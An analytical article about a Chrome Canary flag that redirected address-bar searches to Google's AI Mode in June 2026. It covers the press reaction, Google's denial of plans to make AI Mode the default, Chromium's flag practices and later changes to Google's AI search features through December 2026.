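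According to Windows Report, the commit passed on the disposition (where to open the search) as well as the address, so Ctrl+click, middle-click and Shift+click all worked as they did for an ordinary search. With only the address, every search would have opened in the current tab. Windows Report took this as a sign that the engineer had built the feature "to mirror real search workflows, not just test a concept". Android Authority, which read the commit's description, also called the feature "highly polished". Both relied on the commit, and neither describes trying the clicks.

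The care the engineer evidently took is weak evidence of a plan to launch. Chrome already works out the disposition for ordinary searches, so passing it on may have been a small job. The shortcuts would also have been useful in an experiment, because engineers testing what it was like to use AI Mode for every search would have learned little if their tabs kept disappearing.

Android Authority also noticed that the AI Mode button was still in the address bar, although pressing Enter now did the same thing. The change seemed unfinished, since a team preparing a release would probably have removed the button or replaced it with one that led to the ordinary results page.

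### The tester for whom it failed

Windows Report, Schoon and Android Authority got the flag to work, and Windows Report published a video of it. PiunikaWeb (2026) tested the flag in Canary version 151.0.7876.0 and found that all searches went straight to AI Mode.

The exception was Creative Collaboration's *Your Chrome searches could soon bypass Google Search entirely* (2026), whose writer enabled the flag and still got the usual results page. The next day Shah (2026), writing for the broadcaster ARY News, reported "mixed results across different systems" in *Google Chrome tests new AI Mode to replace standard search results* and mentioned unnamed "other testers" for whom the flag had failed. Shah was probably describing the same single failure, because the article closely resembles Creative Collaboration's, down to the tip to find the flag by typing "Fulfill".

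No one explained why the redirect failed for the writer, who may have had a slightly older build, an account without AI Mode or a different search engine set in Canary. The redirect may also have depended on something that Google had to turn on for each user. It failed for one of the five people known to have tried it, so it was not clearly ready for the public.

### "This is just for exploration"

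The engineer who added the flag wrote in the commit: "This is just for exploration. There are no current plans to push this live." None of the reports names the engineer. Most quoted the note, and it is the main reason the first articles were more cautious than some of their headlines.

Windows Report pointed out that the note did not rule out a later release, and the word "current" does leave that possibility open. Windows Report and Android Authority both said Google had described AI Overviews and AI Mode in similar terms before releasing them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such flags lead to a release.

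An engineer writes a commit note mainly for colleagues who will read the code. It is not a company statement, and the engineer may not have known what senior managers were considering. But the engineer wrote this note before the press found the flag, so unlike Google's later statements, it can't have been a response to bad publicity.

Some reporters slightly changed the meaning of the engineer's note. PiunikaWeb wrote that Google had no immediate plans to bring the feature to the stable version of Chrome, but the engineer didn't mention Stable, and "live" could also cover a trial on a small share of users. *A new Google test is sending Chrome users straight to AI Mode* (Payne, 2026) suggested that Google often builds such things to see how the "plumbing" works and to gather early data on how people use them. The first purpose fits the note well, but gathering usage data would need a trial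 rather than a flag.

### From the first report to the denial

Windows Report published first, and the other reports credit it with the discovery. Engadget and Schoon got the story from Windows Report. Payne's article for the news site Chrome Unboxed relied on Schoon's, and Android Central also got the story from 9to5Google. Android Authority's article appeared at 10:40 AM Eastern Time. Google's management had not yet commented, so these writers' only evidence was the flag, its description and the engineer's note.

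Rajan Patel posted his denial that afternoon in a reply on X to the search consultant Glenn Gabe, according to Android Authority. Engadget updated its article at 3:05 PM and Android Authority updated its own at 3:18 PM. If "afternoon" also meant Eastern Time, Patel posted between noon and 3:05 PM. That was between one hour and 20 minutes and four hours and 25 minutes after Android Authority suggested that Google could be about to change the default.

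Android Central's article, Payne's article and Shah's first article include the commit note but not Patel's denial. Android Central dates the discovery to "Today (June 5)". Shah's first article came out on 6 June, a day after the denial. Shah reported the denial in a second article on 7 June.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) did not cover the story until Monday 8 June. Its writer had been about to publish the previous Friday and was glad to have waited, because the change "just didn't feel" like part of Google's long-term plan. The site had been similarly cautious about Kilpatrick's "soon" in September 2025.

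Engadget revised its story after Google's denial. The first version had the subheading "The company is reportedly bypassing classic search results in its testing browser." That was misleading, because Google bypassed those results only for users who turned on the flag. The new subheading said a Google vice president had confirmed that the company released the feature in error. Engadget also changed its statement that Google seemed "to be mulling the idea", saying only that it "appeared" to have been doing so. It kept the headline, *Google experiments with sending Chrome searches straight to AI*.

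### How the headlines described the flag

Engadget's headline was reasonable, since "experiments" is close to the engineer's own word, "exploration". Windows Report and Schoon both wrote that Chrome "tests" the change, which in software can mean anything from one engineer trying out code to a company measuring the reactions of a million people. Nobody had evidence of more than an engineer trying out code. Both articles made this clear further down, and Schoon's description of a flag that, "when enabled", sends users to AI Mode was perhaps the most accurate short one that day.

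Android Central's headline said Chrome was testing "another massive change to Search". The change would have been massive if Google had made it for everyone, but it affected only people who had found the flag and turned it on. Payne's headline, which said the test "is sending Chrome users straight to AI Mode", was even less accurate. The article itself explained that the flag was off by default and told readers not to panic.

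Android Authority's article about the default also appeared as Creative Collaboration's *Chrome might start routing your Google Searches to AI Mode* (2026), probably under its original headline. On Android Authority's own site, the headline became "Google could make AI Mode the default way to search in Chrome", with the addition "Update: Google says 'no'". The word "could" is defensible, but the writer also called the change "more than likely", based on Google's general push for AI search rather than on anything in the code.

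After the denial, some headlines and articles went too far in the other direction, claiming more than Patel had said. Search Engine Roundtable wrote in its headline that Chrome "Won't Set" AI Mode as the default, and Engadget's update note described the feature as one that "won't be coming to Chrome". Android Authority accurately wrote "Google denies plans" in its second headline.

The least accurate account was TechSpot's, published on 6 June. It began by calling a default AI Mode a "nightmare scenario" that "briefly became a reality". AI Mode was never the default, even in Canary, where users who changed no settings still got the ordinary results page.

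### What Patel denied

In his two-sentence reply to Gabe, Patel called the matter "an error" and then wrote, "We're not planning to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches." Engadget thought the reply was "about as unambiguous" as such statements get, which is fair for the second sentence.

Patel's answer was also firmer than the one Google had given nine months earlier, because he said what Google was not planning, while Robby Stein had only played down Kilpatrick's "soon". PiunikaWeb and TechSpot both cited Kilpatrick's remark as a reason for suspicion, but Patel's word should count for much more because, as a vice president of engineering for Search, he was in a far better position to know than Kilpatrick.

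Patel's denial covered only Google's plans at the time. Android Authority observed that Google could still decide to change the default later, and advised its readers to "breathe easy! For now." In its subheading, it went a little further and told readers that they wouldn't be forced into AI Mode "anytime soon", though Patel gave no period.

He also did not deny that people at Google were looking into the idea. The engineer had already said that someone was exploring it, and a company can explore changes it has no plan to make. The note and the denial are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that Google had some working code for the idea but had not decided to launch it.

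"Chrome searches" covers more than the flag did, because it includes Chrome on phones, where the flag wasn't available. But it leaves out the search box on Google's homepage, the Google app and searches from other browsers. There is no sign that Google was planning a switch in any of those places. Patel was answering a question about Chrome, so his failure to mention them is little reason to suspect one. Still, Search Engine Roundtable was right to report the denial as one about Chrome, because it doesn't establish what Google intended for Search in general.

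The word "default" doesn't rule out an optional setting that sends searches straight to AI Mode. Engadget opened its article by suggesting that Google might give users "the option" to do this, and Payne could imagine the experiment becoming "an optional toggle". Google could add such a setting to Chrome without contradicting Patel, as long as it was off until users turned it on. People who already prefer AI Mode would save a click, and everyone else would keep the results page. The flag was in effect a crude version of this setting, although the engineer didn't describe it as one.

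A trial on a small percentage of users is harder to reconcile with the denial. Google could run one without having decided to change the default for everyone, but the users in the trial would see their default change, and after Patel's statement many would reasonably feel misled.

### What the "error" was

Patel's first sentence is much less clear. Patel wrote only that "this" was an error, and reporters inferred what "this" meant. Gadget Hacks' *Google Search AI Mode Chrome Test Raises Antitrust Questions* noted that the flag had never been on by default, so it was hard to tell what had gone wrong. (The article also reports that Patel made the statement to 9to5Google, but the post is addressed to "Glenn", and PiunikaWeb and Search Engine Roundtable both identify it as a reply to Gabe.)

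Most of the outlets decided that the mistake was letting the public see the flag. Android Authority wrote that the feature "was never meant for a public release", and Engadget's new subheading gave the same explanation. TechSpot wrote that Patel had called "the setting appearing in Chrome's Canary build" an error. This is the most natural reading, and it fits the engineer's note. On this reading, someone wrote the code on purpose, as an exploration, and it then reached the public by mistake.

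One difficulty with this explanation is that Chromium's code is public, and the engineer had given the flag a title and a description for the list of flags that any user can open. An engineer who does that should expect strangers to find the code within days. If the error was the flag's appearance in Canary, it probably happened earlier, when someone approved the commit for the public code instead of keeping the experiment on Google's own computers. That is conjecture, but it would explain why Google then removed the code from Chromium's main branch, as PiunikaWeb reported on 6 June.

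Shah (2026), in *Google Chrome AI Mode default search flag confirmed as an error*, wrote that Google called the redirect "just a coding mistake". Patel did not say that, and the redirect was almost certainly not a coding mistake. The flag's behaviour matched its name and description, and the engineer had thought about it carefully enough to handle Ctrl+click.

Patel may instead have meant that the experiment itself was a mistake. Perhaps an engineer or a small team tried the idea without asking the people responsible for Search, who would have said no. This sometimes happens at large companies, and the second sentence of the reply would then explain the first, because no one should have tried something Google wasn't planning. But no one at Google has described such a disagreement, so this is also conjecture.

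Other writers doubted that there had been an error. TechSpot wondered whether Patel was telling the truth or responding to the outcry over a feature that Google had intended to put in Canary. PiunikaWeb wasn't taking the denial "at face value" either. The year before, Google had sent its writer a survey asking whether users preferred ordinary search or AI Mode. PiunikaWeb also mentioned a floating search box, code-named Project Loom, that had appeared in Canary the previous week. Users could open it from anywhere on their computer with a keyboard shortcut.

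The survey and the floating box are good evidence that Google wants people to use AI more, which the company says openly, but they aren't evidence that Patel's statement was false. A company would want to know which kind of search people prefer whether it planned to replace the results page, keep it or offer a choice, and someone who opens a floating AI box has chosen to use it.

The engineer had written that there were no current plans to launch the feature before any of the critics knew about the flag, which also counts against the theory that Google backed down under pressure. PiunikaWeb wrote of "hours of heavy criticism" before Patel replied, and that criticism may well explain why a vice president answered a post about a hidden setting. It could also explain why he chose the word "error", which sounds more final than "exploration". But there is no evidence that Google had a launch plan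 to abandon, so if it did change its mind that afternoon, it was about leaving the experiment in public view.

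## How much a hidden flag says about Google's plans

Windows Report did not find the engineer's note very reassuring, arguing that Google's "just exploring" disclaimer "has come before every major AI search rollout Google has made", including AI Overviews and AI Mode. Android Authority made the same point more briefly. If they are right, the note's denial of launch plans almost suggests that Google will launch the feature.

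Neither article quotes an earlier disclaimer or names anyone who made one. For AI Mode, the closest candidate is Google's March 2025 announcement, which called it a "limited, opt-in experience" in Labs. The case is somewhat similar, because Google presented AI Mode as an experiment and then dropped the sign-up requirement in the US eleven weeks later. But the announcement invited paying subscribers to use a named product that Google had already launched, while the engineer in June was telling colleagues that nobody currently planned to launch anything. A similar note in the code from before AI Overviews or AI Mode came out would be a proper match. One may exist, but neither outlet produced it.

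Similar wording appears elsewhere in Chrome's code. In Chromium's list of flags for iPhones, one entry opens an AI Mode prototype with "temporary" explorations of the interface. On 3 June 2026, two days before the Windows Report article, engineers added a closer parallel, a flags-page entry for Project Loom, the floating search box. The entry's author described Loom as an early prototype with no near-term launch plans, according to Chrome Story's *Chrome's Everywhere Omnibox Gains an Official chrome://flags Toggle* (2026).

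Loom gives some support to Windows Report's warning. By September, Webdesigner Depot's *Google Is Testing a Search Bar That Works Outside Chrome* reported that Google was still working on Loom, and Chrome Unboxed had found a "massive surge of commits" for it. So an engineer's disclaimer doesn't mean that work is about to stop. But Google kept building Loom, whereas it removed the June flag's code almost at once.

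### What became of earlier AI Mode tests in Chrome

Reporters found at least eight AI Mode features in test builds of Chrome between June 2025 and 4 June 2026. The first was a button in the New Tab search box, described in Android Authority's *Google may soon add AI Mode to the Chrome browser* (2025). An "@aimode" shortcut followed later in June 2025, reported in Windows Report's *Chrome is quietly adding AI Mode shortcut to address bar*. A user typed "@aimode" in the address bar, pressed Tab or Space and entered a question. The shortcut worked much like Chrome's existing "@gemini" shortcut, according to Android Central's *AI Mode in Chrome could gain a neat shortcut for quicker interactions*.

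On Android, the address bar's prompt changed from "Search Google or type URL" to "Search AI Mode or type URL", according to Windows Report's *Google Chrome for Android Tests "Search AI Mode" Prompt in Address Bar*. That article and the one on "@aimode" are undated, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Mode In Chrome Search Bar (Desktop & Android)* (2025) dates the Android report to the morning of 30 June and the desktop one to the week before.

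In July, Android Authority's *Google is changing Chrome's new tab page to bring AI Mode front-and-center* (2025) reported a button for Android's New Tab page. Windows Report's *AI Mode Pops Up in Chrome's Search Bar and Lens* reported three more flags. That article is also undated, but it mentions the British launch of 28 July.

| Date seen | Feature | What it did | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
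| 11 June 2025 | Button in the New Tab search box, computers | Opened a box for an AI Mode question | Released from late July 2025 | Android Authority |
| Late June 2025 | "@aimode" shortcut, computers | Sent the question typed after it to AI Mode | Unknown | Windows Report |
| 30 June 2025 | "Search AI Mode or type URL", Android | Replaced "Search Google" in the address bar's prompt | Unknown | Windows Report |
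| 14 July 2025 | Button on the New Tab page, Android | Opened AI Mode | Released in the US on 5 November 2025 | Android Authority |
| After 28 July 2025 | Address-bar button, computers | Sent typed text to AI Mode when clicked | Released in the US from September 2025 | Windows Report |
| After 28 July 2025 | Shortcut shown during typing, Android | Offered AI Mode for the text in the address bar | Unknown | Windows Report |
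| After 28 July 2025 | Follow-up questions in Google Lens | Took questions about an image search to AI Mode | Unknown, but Google released a similar feature for web pages in September 2025 | Windows Report |
| 3 June 2026 | Flags-page entry for Project Loom, computers | Turned on a floating AI search box | Still in development in September 2026 | Chrome Story |

Google definitely released three of the eight. The New Tab button came out about six weeks after the first report, and the Android button came out just under four months after. So a flag can be a good early sign of a new button.

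But nearly all of these features added an entry point without changing what the Enter key does, while the June flag replaced the default destination. A new button is fairly safe to release because people who don't want it can ignore it, which isn't possible with a change to Enter. Google's readiness to ship buttons is therefore weak evidence of whether it would ship the redirect.

The Android prompt may be an exception. Windows Report later wrote that Google had been trying AI Mode as "a search engine alternative to Google Search" in Chrome on Android, probably referring to the same test. If AI Mode replaced the search engine, every typed search would have gone there, and the test would be the June flag's closest forerunner. But the original article described the new wording as adding an option and didn't show where an ordinary search ended up. Two weeks later, a phone running Chrome Beta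 still displayed "Search Google or type URL", but this was on the New Tab page, so it doesn't prove that Google had dropped the other prompt.

### The flags nobody follows up

All three tests in the table with a clear ending led to releases, so counting only those would suggest that Google releases everything it tries. Three other features have no known outcome and no similar release. They may have failed, or Google may have shipped them in another form. If all three failed, the table contains as many failures as releases.

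This gap is typical of reporting on software. Readers remember the flags that led to released features, because Google announces those features and reporters write about them again. When Google abandons a feature, its flag disappears from a list, usually without anyone noticing.

Reporters also choose which flags to cover. Peter.sh's list of Chrome's experimental switches, *These are the 1,554 command line switches and 4,824 feature flags*, shows how many they pass over. One typical entry adds support for mathematical notation to Android's accessibility tools. Reporters prefer features that many people would notice and that fit what Google is already doing, and such features are probably more likely than average to ship. The June flag instead got attention for how much it would change if Google released it.

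Some changes reach users without any reported flag. Li (2026) found in *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar* that Chrome 145 had a new menu for adding images, files and recent tabs to an AI Mode question. Choosing an item turned the address bar into a larger box with a four-colour glow.

Digital Citizen's *Chrome Sends AI Prompts in the Address Bar to AI Mode* describes something closer to a change of default. In Stable, clicking one of Chrome's suggested questions about the open page opened a side panel with ordinary Google results and an AI Overview. In Beta, the panel appeared briefly, then AI Mode opened in a new tab. No visible flag controlled this. The change affected only a few suggested questions, and the panel's brief appearance suggests unfinished work or even a bug. But unlike the June flag, it changed the destination for people who had not enabled anything.

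### What Chromium's rules say about flags

Chromium's guidelines require Chrome's engineers to put a switch in the code for every new feature unless it isn't feasible. Even a one-line change needs one if it could affect stability, performance or usability. Since nearly every released feature once had a switch, examples of switches that led to releases are easy to find, but they don't show how many other switches were never followed by a release.

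Adding an entry to the public flags page is a separate, optional step. Chromium's *Adding a new feature flag in chrome://flags* lists the work involved: an engineer edits five files, runs some tests and sets an expiry version. Nobody translates the descriptions, according to comments in the iPhone flag list, because they are for developers and testers rather than ordinary users. The engineer behind the June experiment therefore made a small extra effort so that other people could try the redirect. The redirect was probably easy to build too, because the address-bar button could already send typed text to AI Mode.

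A flag's expiry version is a poor guide to a release date. Under the ownership rules by ellyjones and avi, engineers have "lots of slack" and can change the version later. Some teams pick a round number so they can remove several flags at once. In one example, a team expects to launch a feature in version 101 but sets its flag to expire in version 105.

Expiry also happens in stages, as ellyjones and avi explain. Suppose, for illustration, that the June engineer had chosen version 155 as the flag's expiry. The flag would have stayed on the list through version 155. In versions 156 and 157, it would have appeared only if the user turned on another flag that temporarily restores expired ones. From version 158, it would have been removed permanently.

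A flag's disappearance is just as hard to interpret. Under *Chrome Flag Ownership*, an older set of Chromium rules, a flag ends when its feature either becomes standard or is cancelled. Chrome's flags page had about 600 entries at the time, many of them obsolete. Successful features lose their flags too. Pureinfotech's *How to disable 'AI Mode' in address bar and new tab* warns that the flags people once used to hide Chrome's AI Mode buttons no longer work, and gives Windows Registry settings instead.

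Even Chrome's engineers can't always tell from a switch whether a feature is live. By December 2025, one of them was deleting two old switches for the New Tab button in Chromium's *[omnibox][next] Clean up `kNtpSearchboxComposeEntrypoint`*. One was on by default. The other was officially off, but another part of the code checked it in a way that in effect turned the button on for every eligible user. The engineer asked the team responsible for the New Tab search box, who confirmed that they meant the feature to be fully launched. An outsider who looked only at the second switch would have thought the button was off, though it had been public for months.

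### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change an estimate. This example uses only invented numbers and leaves out Patel's denial.

Suppose that before June someone thought there was a 10% chance that Google would make AI Mode the default destination in Chrome within a year. Out of 1,000 companies in Google's position, that person would expect 100 to make the switch and 900 not to.

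Suppose 50% of the companies that will switch would have a flag like June's. The rest might test their plan on their own staff, or use a setting that never appears on the flags page. Suppose 30% of the companies that won't switch would also have one, because an engineer can try the idea with little work and without anyone committing to release it.

| | Will switch | Won't switch |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 900 |
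| Companies where the flag turns up | 50 | 270 |

Of the 320 companies with the flag, 50 will switch, so finding the flag raises the estimate from 10% to about 16% (50 ÷ 320). The increase is small because the flag is only 1.7 times as likely at a company with a plan as at one without (50% ÷ 30%). If the prototype had been expensive, few companies would have built one without a plan, and finding the flag would have raised the estimate more.

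The same method works for the engineer's note. Suppose engineers write such a note for 80% of the flags at companies that won't switch, but for only 40% at companies that will. That leaves 216 flags with notes in the first group and 20 in the second. The estimate falls to 20 ÷ 236, or about 8%, slightly below the starting estimate.

Windows Report would presumably reject the 40% figure. If a disclaimer comes before every rollout, all 50 flags at the companies that will switch should have one, and the estimate becomes 50 ÷ 266, or about 19%. So even if Windows Report is right about the earlier disclaimers, a switch is unlikely given both the flag and the note. The note would be a strong sign of a launch only if engineers usually left it out of experiments that don't lead to one, but those are the experiments where they have the most reason to include it.

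The starting estimate matters more than the flag. Someone who started at 30% would be at 42% after learning of the flag, before considering the note. To reach 50%, they would have to start at about 38%. Android Authority, which called the change "more than likely", must have started fairly high or thought the flag was much stronger evidence than it is in this example, although its prediction had no time limit.

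A trial on the public would be much better evidence. Suppose reporters had discovered that Google had been sending searches from 5% of ordinary Chrome users to AI Mode for several months. Half of the companies that will switch might run a trial like that, but perhaps only 2% of the others, because it would annoy many people and take a lot of staff time. That gives 50 trials at companies that will switch and 18 at companies that won't, so the estimate rises from 10% to about 74%.

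Chromium's guidelines tell engineers to run this kind of experiment when they want to measure how a launch affects a feature's use. If Google were serious about changing the default, it would probably run one at some point, and people would notice when they pressed Enter and AI Mode opened.

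## June to December 2026: what Google changed after the denial

In early December 2026, a search typed into Chrome's address bar still opened the results page when the user pressed Enter. Since the denial on 5 June, Google had tried or released at least nine changes that made AI answers easier to reach, but none changed that default.

The evidence that searches still lead to regular results is more direct for Google's homepage than for Chrome. *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026), published on 20 November, says that people who typed a query there and pressed Enter, or clicked a suggestion, should still see regular results. For Chrome's address bar, the evidence is that nobody has reported a change. This is strong evidence because a switch would affect everyone who searches Google from Chrome, and reporters that month covered details as small as a button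 missing from one person's private window.

PiunikaWeb reported on 6 June that Google had removed the June flag's code from Chromium's main branch, before the flag was due to expire. Testers should have lost the setting within days, and no one has reported seeing it again. Google could easily restore the code, but after the reaction in June, it might prefer to run any further test of the redirect out of public view.

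| Date (2026) | Change | Status | What a user who chooses nothing sees | Getting to AI Mode takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | AI Mode button in Chrome's toolbar | Test in Canary, behind a flag | No change | One click, after setting up the button |
| 11 August | Homepage without the Google Search button, for signed-out visitors | Test | Three AI buttons in its place | One click |
| 26 August | AI Mode in the address bar, UK | Release | The usual results page | One click |
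| 27 August | AI Overviews that open in full, on computers | Test at first, then all searches for definitions by 11 November | A long AI answer above the links | Typing a follow-up question |
| 15 September | AI Mode button in the results page's search bar | Test | The usual results and one more button | One click |
| Late September | AI Mode and image buttons under the New Tab search box | Apparently a release | Two more buttons | One click |
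| 17 November | AI sidebar on the New Tab page | Test in Canary | No change outside Canary | One click |
| 19 November | Homepage with a sidebar and no Google Search button | Release, worldwide | Ordinary results after pressing Enter | One click |
| 25 November | Homepage AI Mode button that switches back and forth | Release | Ordinary search | One click, and another to go back |

### June to August: a toolbar button and a new homepage

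The toolbar button took more steps to turn on than the June flag. According to Android Authority's *Google is testing adding an AI Mode shortcut right in Chrome's toolbar*, users had to turn on a flag in Canary, open a new tab, choose Customize and switch the button on. One click then opened a panel beside the current page, where they could ask about the page and add files. Google was testing the button on computers and on Android, and had apparently not settled on a name, though "Browse with AI" was one possibility.

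Google fully released AI Mode in Chrome's address bar in Britain on 26 August, about eleven months after the American rollout began. Cubbins (2026) reported in *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK* that people could include their open tabs in a question, upload images and ask follow-up questions.

Google's homepage changed more noticeably. On 11 August, TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button* described a version for signed-out visitors. It kept "I'm Feeling Lucky" but replaced the classic search button with "Create images", "Ask about files" and "Brainstorm". "Brainstorm" led straight to AI Mode. Signing in restored the old design.

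Google had not commented on the new homepage. TechSpot thought the company might eventually call it another test that the public was never supposed to see, and wrote that such "errors" were "starting to pile up" into solid proof that something bigger was coming. But the homepage is a poor example of an error, because people saw it without changing any settings, as they would in a deliberate trial.

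TechSpot was right that something was coming, since Google released a very similar homepage in November. But nobody reported that either version sent ordinary searches to AI Mode, so the homepage is weak evidence that the June flag was a preview of a planned switch.

### AI Overviews that open in full

The change that most affected ordinary searches was to the results page. Google's servers produce that page, so the company can redesign it for every browser at once, without a flag or a new version of Chrome. On 27 August Chris Long, a co-founder of the SEO agency Nectiv, posted a search for "algorithmic" in which the AI Overview and the "Ask anything" box were already fully open. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, got the same result and called it a test.

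People no longer had to click "Show more" to bring up the box. They still had to write a question and send it, so few people are likely to end up in AI Mode this way by accident.

The results people saw before clicking anything changed much more. When Kerns asked Google on a computer to define various things, it showed a fully open overview every time. Many filled the browser window, so the linked results appeared only after scrolling. On a phone, the same searches still gave a short overview with a button to see the rest. The first screen after a search for "algorithmic" on a computer could therefore look much as it would have with the June flag on, but the results page still had its list of websites further down.

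The longer answer pushes that list down even if nobody reads the answer. If people still behave as they did in the small study PPC Land cited, the new design saves most of them a click but shows them a lot of text they will skip. Schwartz called the change "not good for publishers, not good at all", and said everyone had probably expected it.

Google began with the searches where a full answer is easiest to defend. Someone who looks up "algorithmic" usually wants one short, settled meaning, and Google has shown dictionary entries above the links for years. But the sites listed for "best hotels in London" will probably give conflicting recommendations, as sites did when Nilay Patel searched for "best Chromebook".

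There is little sign that the design spread to such searches in the autumn. Kerns had already found Google expanding overviews for every definition tried in August, so the November report that it was doing so for all definitions may not mark an increase from the "some queries" of August. Google may just have stopped treating the change as a test.

Long wrote that Google "continues to push AI Mode as the default search experience", and the headline on Schwartz's article described AI Overviews as "pushing searchers into AI Mode". Both descriptions blur the difference between an answer in AI Overviews and a conversation in AI Mode. Google had begun showing a fuller answer automatically for one kind of search, but searchers entered AI Mode only if they asked a second question.

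The answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode may also have become more alike. In November Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model for everyone in AI Mode. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported on 12 November that Google was also using Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, so the same model now answers those questions in both places. A person with a difficult question has less reason than before to go to AI Mode for a better first answer, and would go mainly to continue the conversation.

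### September: more buttons around the results

By September, Google had put an AI Mode button almost everywhere except in the search bar at the top of the results page. It then tested one there. On 15 September, Dwayne Cubbins, the PiunikaWeb writer who had covered the British release, complained on X that the normal search button seemed to be gone. "Now I have to hit Enter to continue with the regular search," he wrote.

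Two days later, Schwartz (2026) got the button to appear, but only for some queries and suggestions, and could still search normally (*Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page*). Google may have been testing several versions. In the version Cubbins saw, pressing Enter still led to the results page. But a person searching with the mouse would have found a button for AI Mode and none for ordinary search, and could easily have clicked the AI Mode button out of habit.

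Similar buttons appeared in Chrome itself later that month. *How to remove Chrome's AI Mode & Create Image buttons* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) describes one for AI Mode and one for making images, both under the New Tab search box, and explains how to hide them with a flag. The buttons appeared by default, whereas in June people had needed a flag to send their searches to AI Mode.

In *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, published in TIME on 29 September, Chow (2026) wrote that Google was making it easier to move from search results to AI conversations, with major implications for publishers and retailers that depend on visits to their websites. Nearly everything Google did that summer made that move easier. The title's "quietly" is fair for the expanded overviews, which Google had not officially announced when Kerns wrote about them, but less so for AI Mode in general,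 which Google's executives had promoted on stage in May.

### November: a missing button and a new switch

For two weeks in November, some people thought Google might be making AI Mode less prominent. Len Raleigh, who runs the marketing company Optimize My Firm, found no AI Mode button on Google's homepage in a private Chrome window. He still had the button on other machines and thought its absence was a test. On 13 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* that Glenn Gabe had seen a results page without the AI Mode tab and an AI Overview without the "Ask anything" box. Gabe wondered whether Google was really testing the removal of AI Mode.

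After the first sighting, Steele (2026) hoped in *Google spent months pushing AI mode* that "we might get our blue links back". She also suggested that Google might be weighing whether AI Mode was worth offering to people it could not track and target with ads, which would explain the private window. But neither she nor Schwartz could reproduce what Raleigh saw, and Schwartz could not reproduce Gabe's page either.

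*Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the likelier explanation, which is that Google takes a feature away from a small group of searchers to compare them with everyone else. Google did the same with Chrome's photo picker, so such a test doesn't necessarily mean it is considering removing the button for everyone. Google's next releases also make a retreat from AI Mode look unlikely.

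On 19 November, Robby Stein announced a sidebar for the desktop homepage that let people return to their recent AI searches. He said that people were bringing more questions "that aren't just one and done", and that the sidebar had "made a big difference" in testing. Chrome seemed to be getting a similar sidebar. Two days earlier, in *Chrome Canary tests AI sidebar on the New Tab page*, Sudhanshu K (2026) had reported one with shortcuts to AI Mode and recent history.

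Mehta reported that Google was removing the Google Search button worldwide and replacing it with buttons for making images, uploading files and brainstorming with Gemini. Those three options had previously been in the "+" menu beside the search box. Stein's post did not mention the removal. Mehta also suggested that Google's August test of the redesign might have produced the improvement Stein described. But Stein credited only the sidebar, so his post gives no evidence that people search better without the button.

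The old homepage had a large button labeled "Google Search", and the new one has AI tools in its place. Losing the button makes no difference to someone who types and presses Enter, but it might to someone who doesn't know what to click.

The last change before December came on 25 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, showed that the homepage's AI Mode button now toggled the page between ordinary search and AI Mode. The AI Mode side had the sidebar and a set of suggested prompts. Schwartz compared the toggle to Pivot Search, which Yahoo had announced earlier that month.

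Unlike a link, a switch can stay where the user leaves it. Schwartz does not report that the homepage remembers the choice on the next visit. If Google added that, one click could send all of a person's later homepage searches to AI Mode, and they might well forget that they had chosen it.

### The denial six months later

Rajan Patel's denial still holds if taken literally. Nobody has since reported a trial that changed what pressing Enter does in Chrome. Six months is too short to rule out a plan, but if Google had been close to releasing the redirect in June and had only backed away because of the criticism, as some writers suspected, someone would probably have reported a trial by now.

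Patel's denial on X covered only Chrome, and several of the changes Google made in those months were to its homepage. Google could have sent homepage searches to AI Mode by default without contradicting him, but it didn't. This is modest evidence that Google wanted to keep the results page for reasons beyond consistency with his denial.

The critics are partly right that Google is gradually weakening the substance of its denial. Many people who were relieved in June presumably cared more about still getting websites when they searched than about what the page was called. When they look up definitions on a computer, they now often have to scroll to find any websites. The buttons matter less because people can ignore them, although a button for an ordinary search is getting harder to find.

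But Patel never promised that links would fill a certain share of the results page, and the erosion has been limited so far. The flag sent every query to AI Mode, and nothing Google has released since June does that. The critics' case would be much stronger if overviews began to open in full for searches like "best hotels in London", especially on phones, where people would have to scroll through several screens to get past a long answer.

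## What pushes Google towards a switch and what holds it back

By May 2026, a year after AI Mode opened to everyone in the US, more than a billion people were using it each month. Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, a post on Google's blog, that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. The average query was three times as long as a traditional one. This rapid growth makes AI Mode an obvious candidate for the default search destination.

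AI Mode looks tiny in other measurements. Search Engine Journal cites data from a research firm that records the online activity of a sample of people, called a panel. AI Mode accounted for 0.06% of the panel's desktop events in the US in December 2025 and 0.16% in March 2026. In the EU and UK, it rose from 0.06% to 0.21%, overtaking the US even though AI Mode reached Europe later.

### What the two sets of figures count

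Google counts anyone who uses AI Mode at least once in a month as a monthly user, whereas the panel measures how much people use it. Someone who makes 99 ordinary searches and one AI Mode search in March counts as a user for that month, but AI Mode gets only 1% of that person's searches. The panel figures also leave out phones, and Search Engine Journal doesn't define an "event". If events include every page a person opens, AI Mode's share of searches alone would be higher than the panel figure.

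A June 2026 analysis of data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, found that AI Mode handled 0.34% of Google searches from January to April, according to *The SERP Stops Being the Default Between 2028 and 2030* (Forrester, 2026). SERP stands for "search engine results page". Duane Forrester runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and he acknowledges that he has a stake in the subject.

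A rough calculation shows how far apart the two sets of figures are. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 417 billion a month. AI Mode's 0.34% share would be 1.4 billion searches a month, or 1.4 for each of its billion users. That average is barely possible, since a monthly user must make at least one search. The analysis probably missed some use of AI Mode, and Google may also be counting people who ended up there from an AI Overview. But even if the analysis included only a quarter of AI Mode searches, the average user would make fewer than six a month.

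The two sets of figures are much closer on growth. A rise from 0.06% to 0.16% in one quarter is more than a doubling, as Google said.

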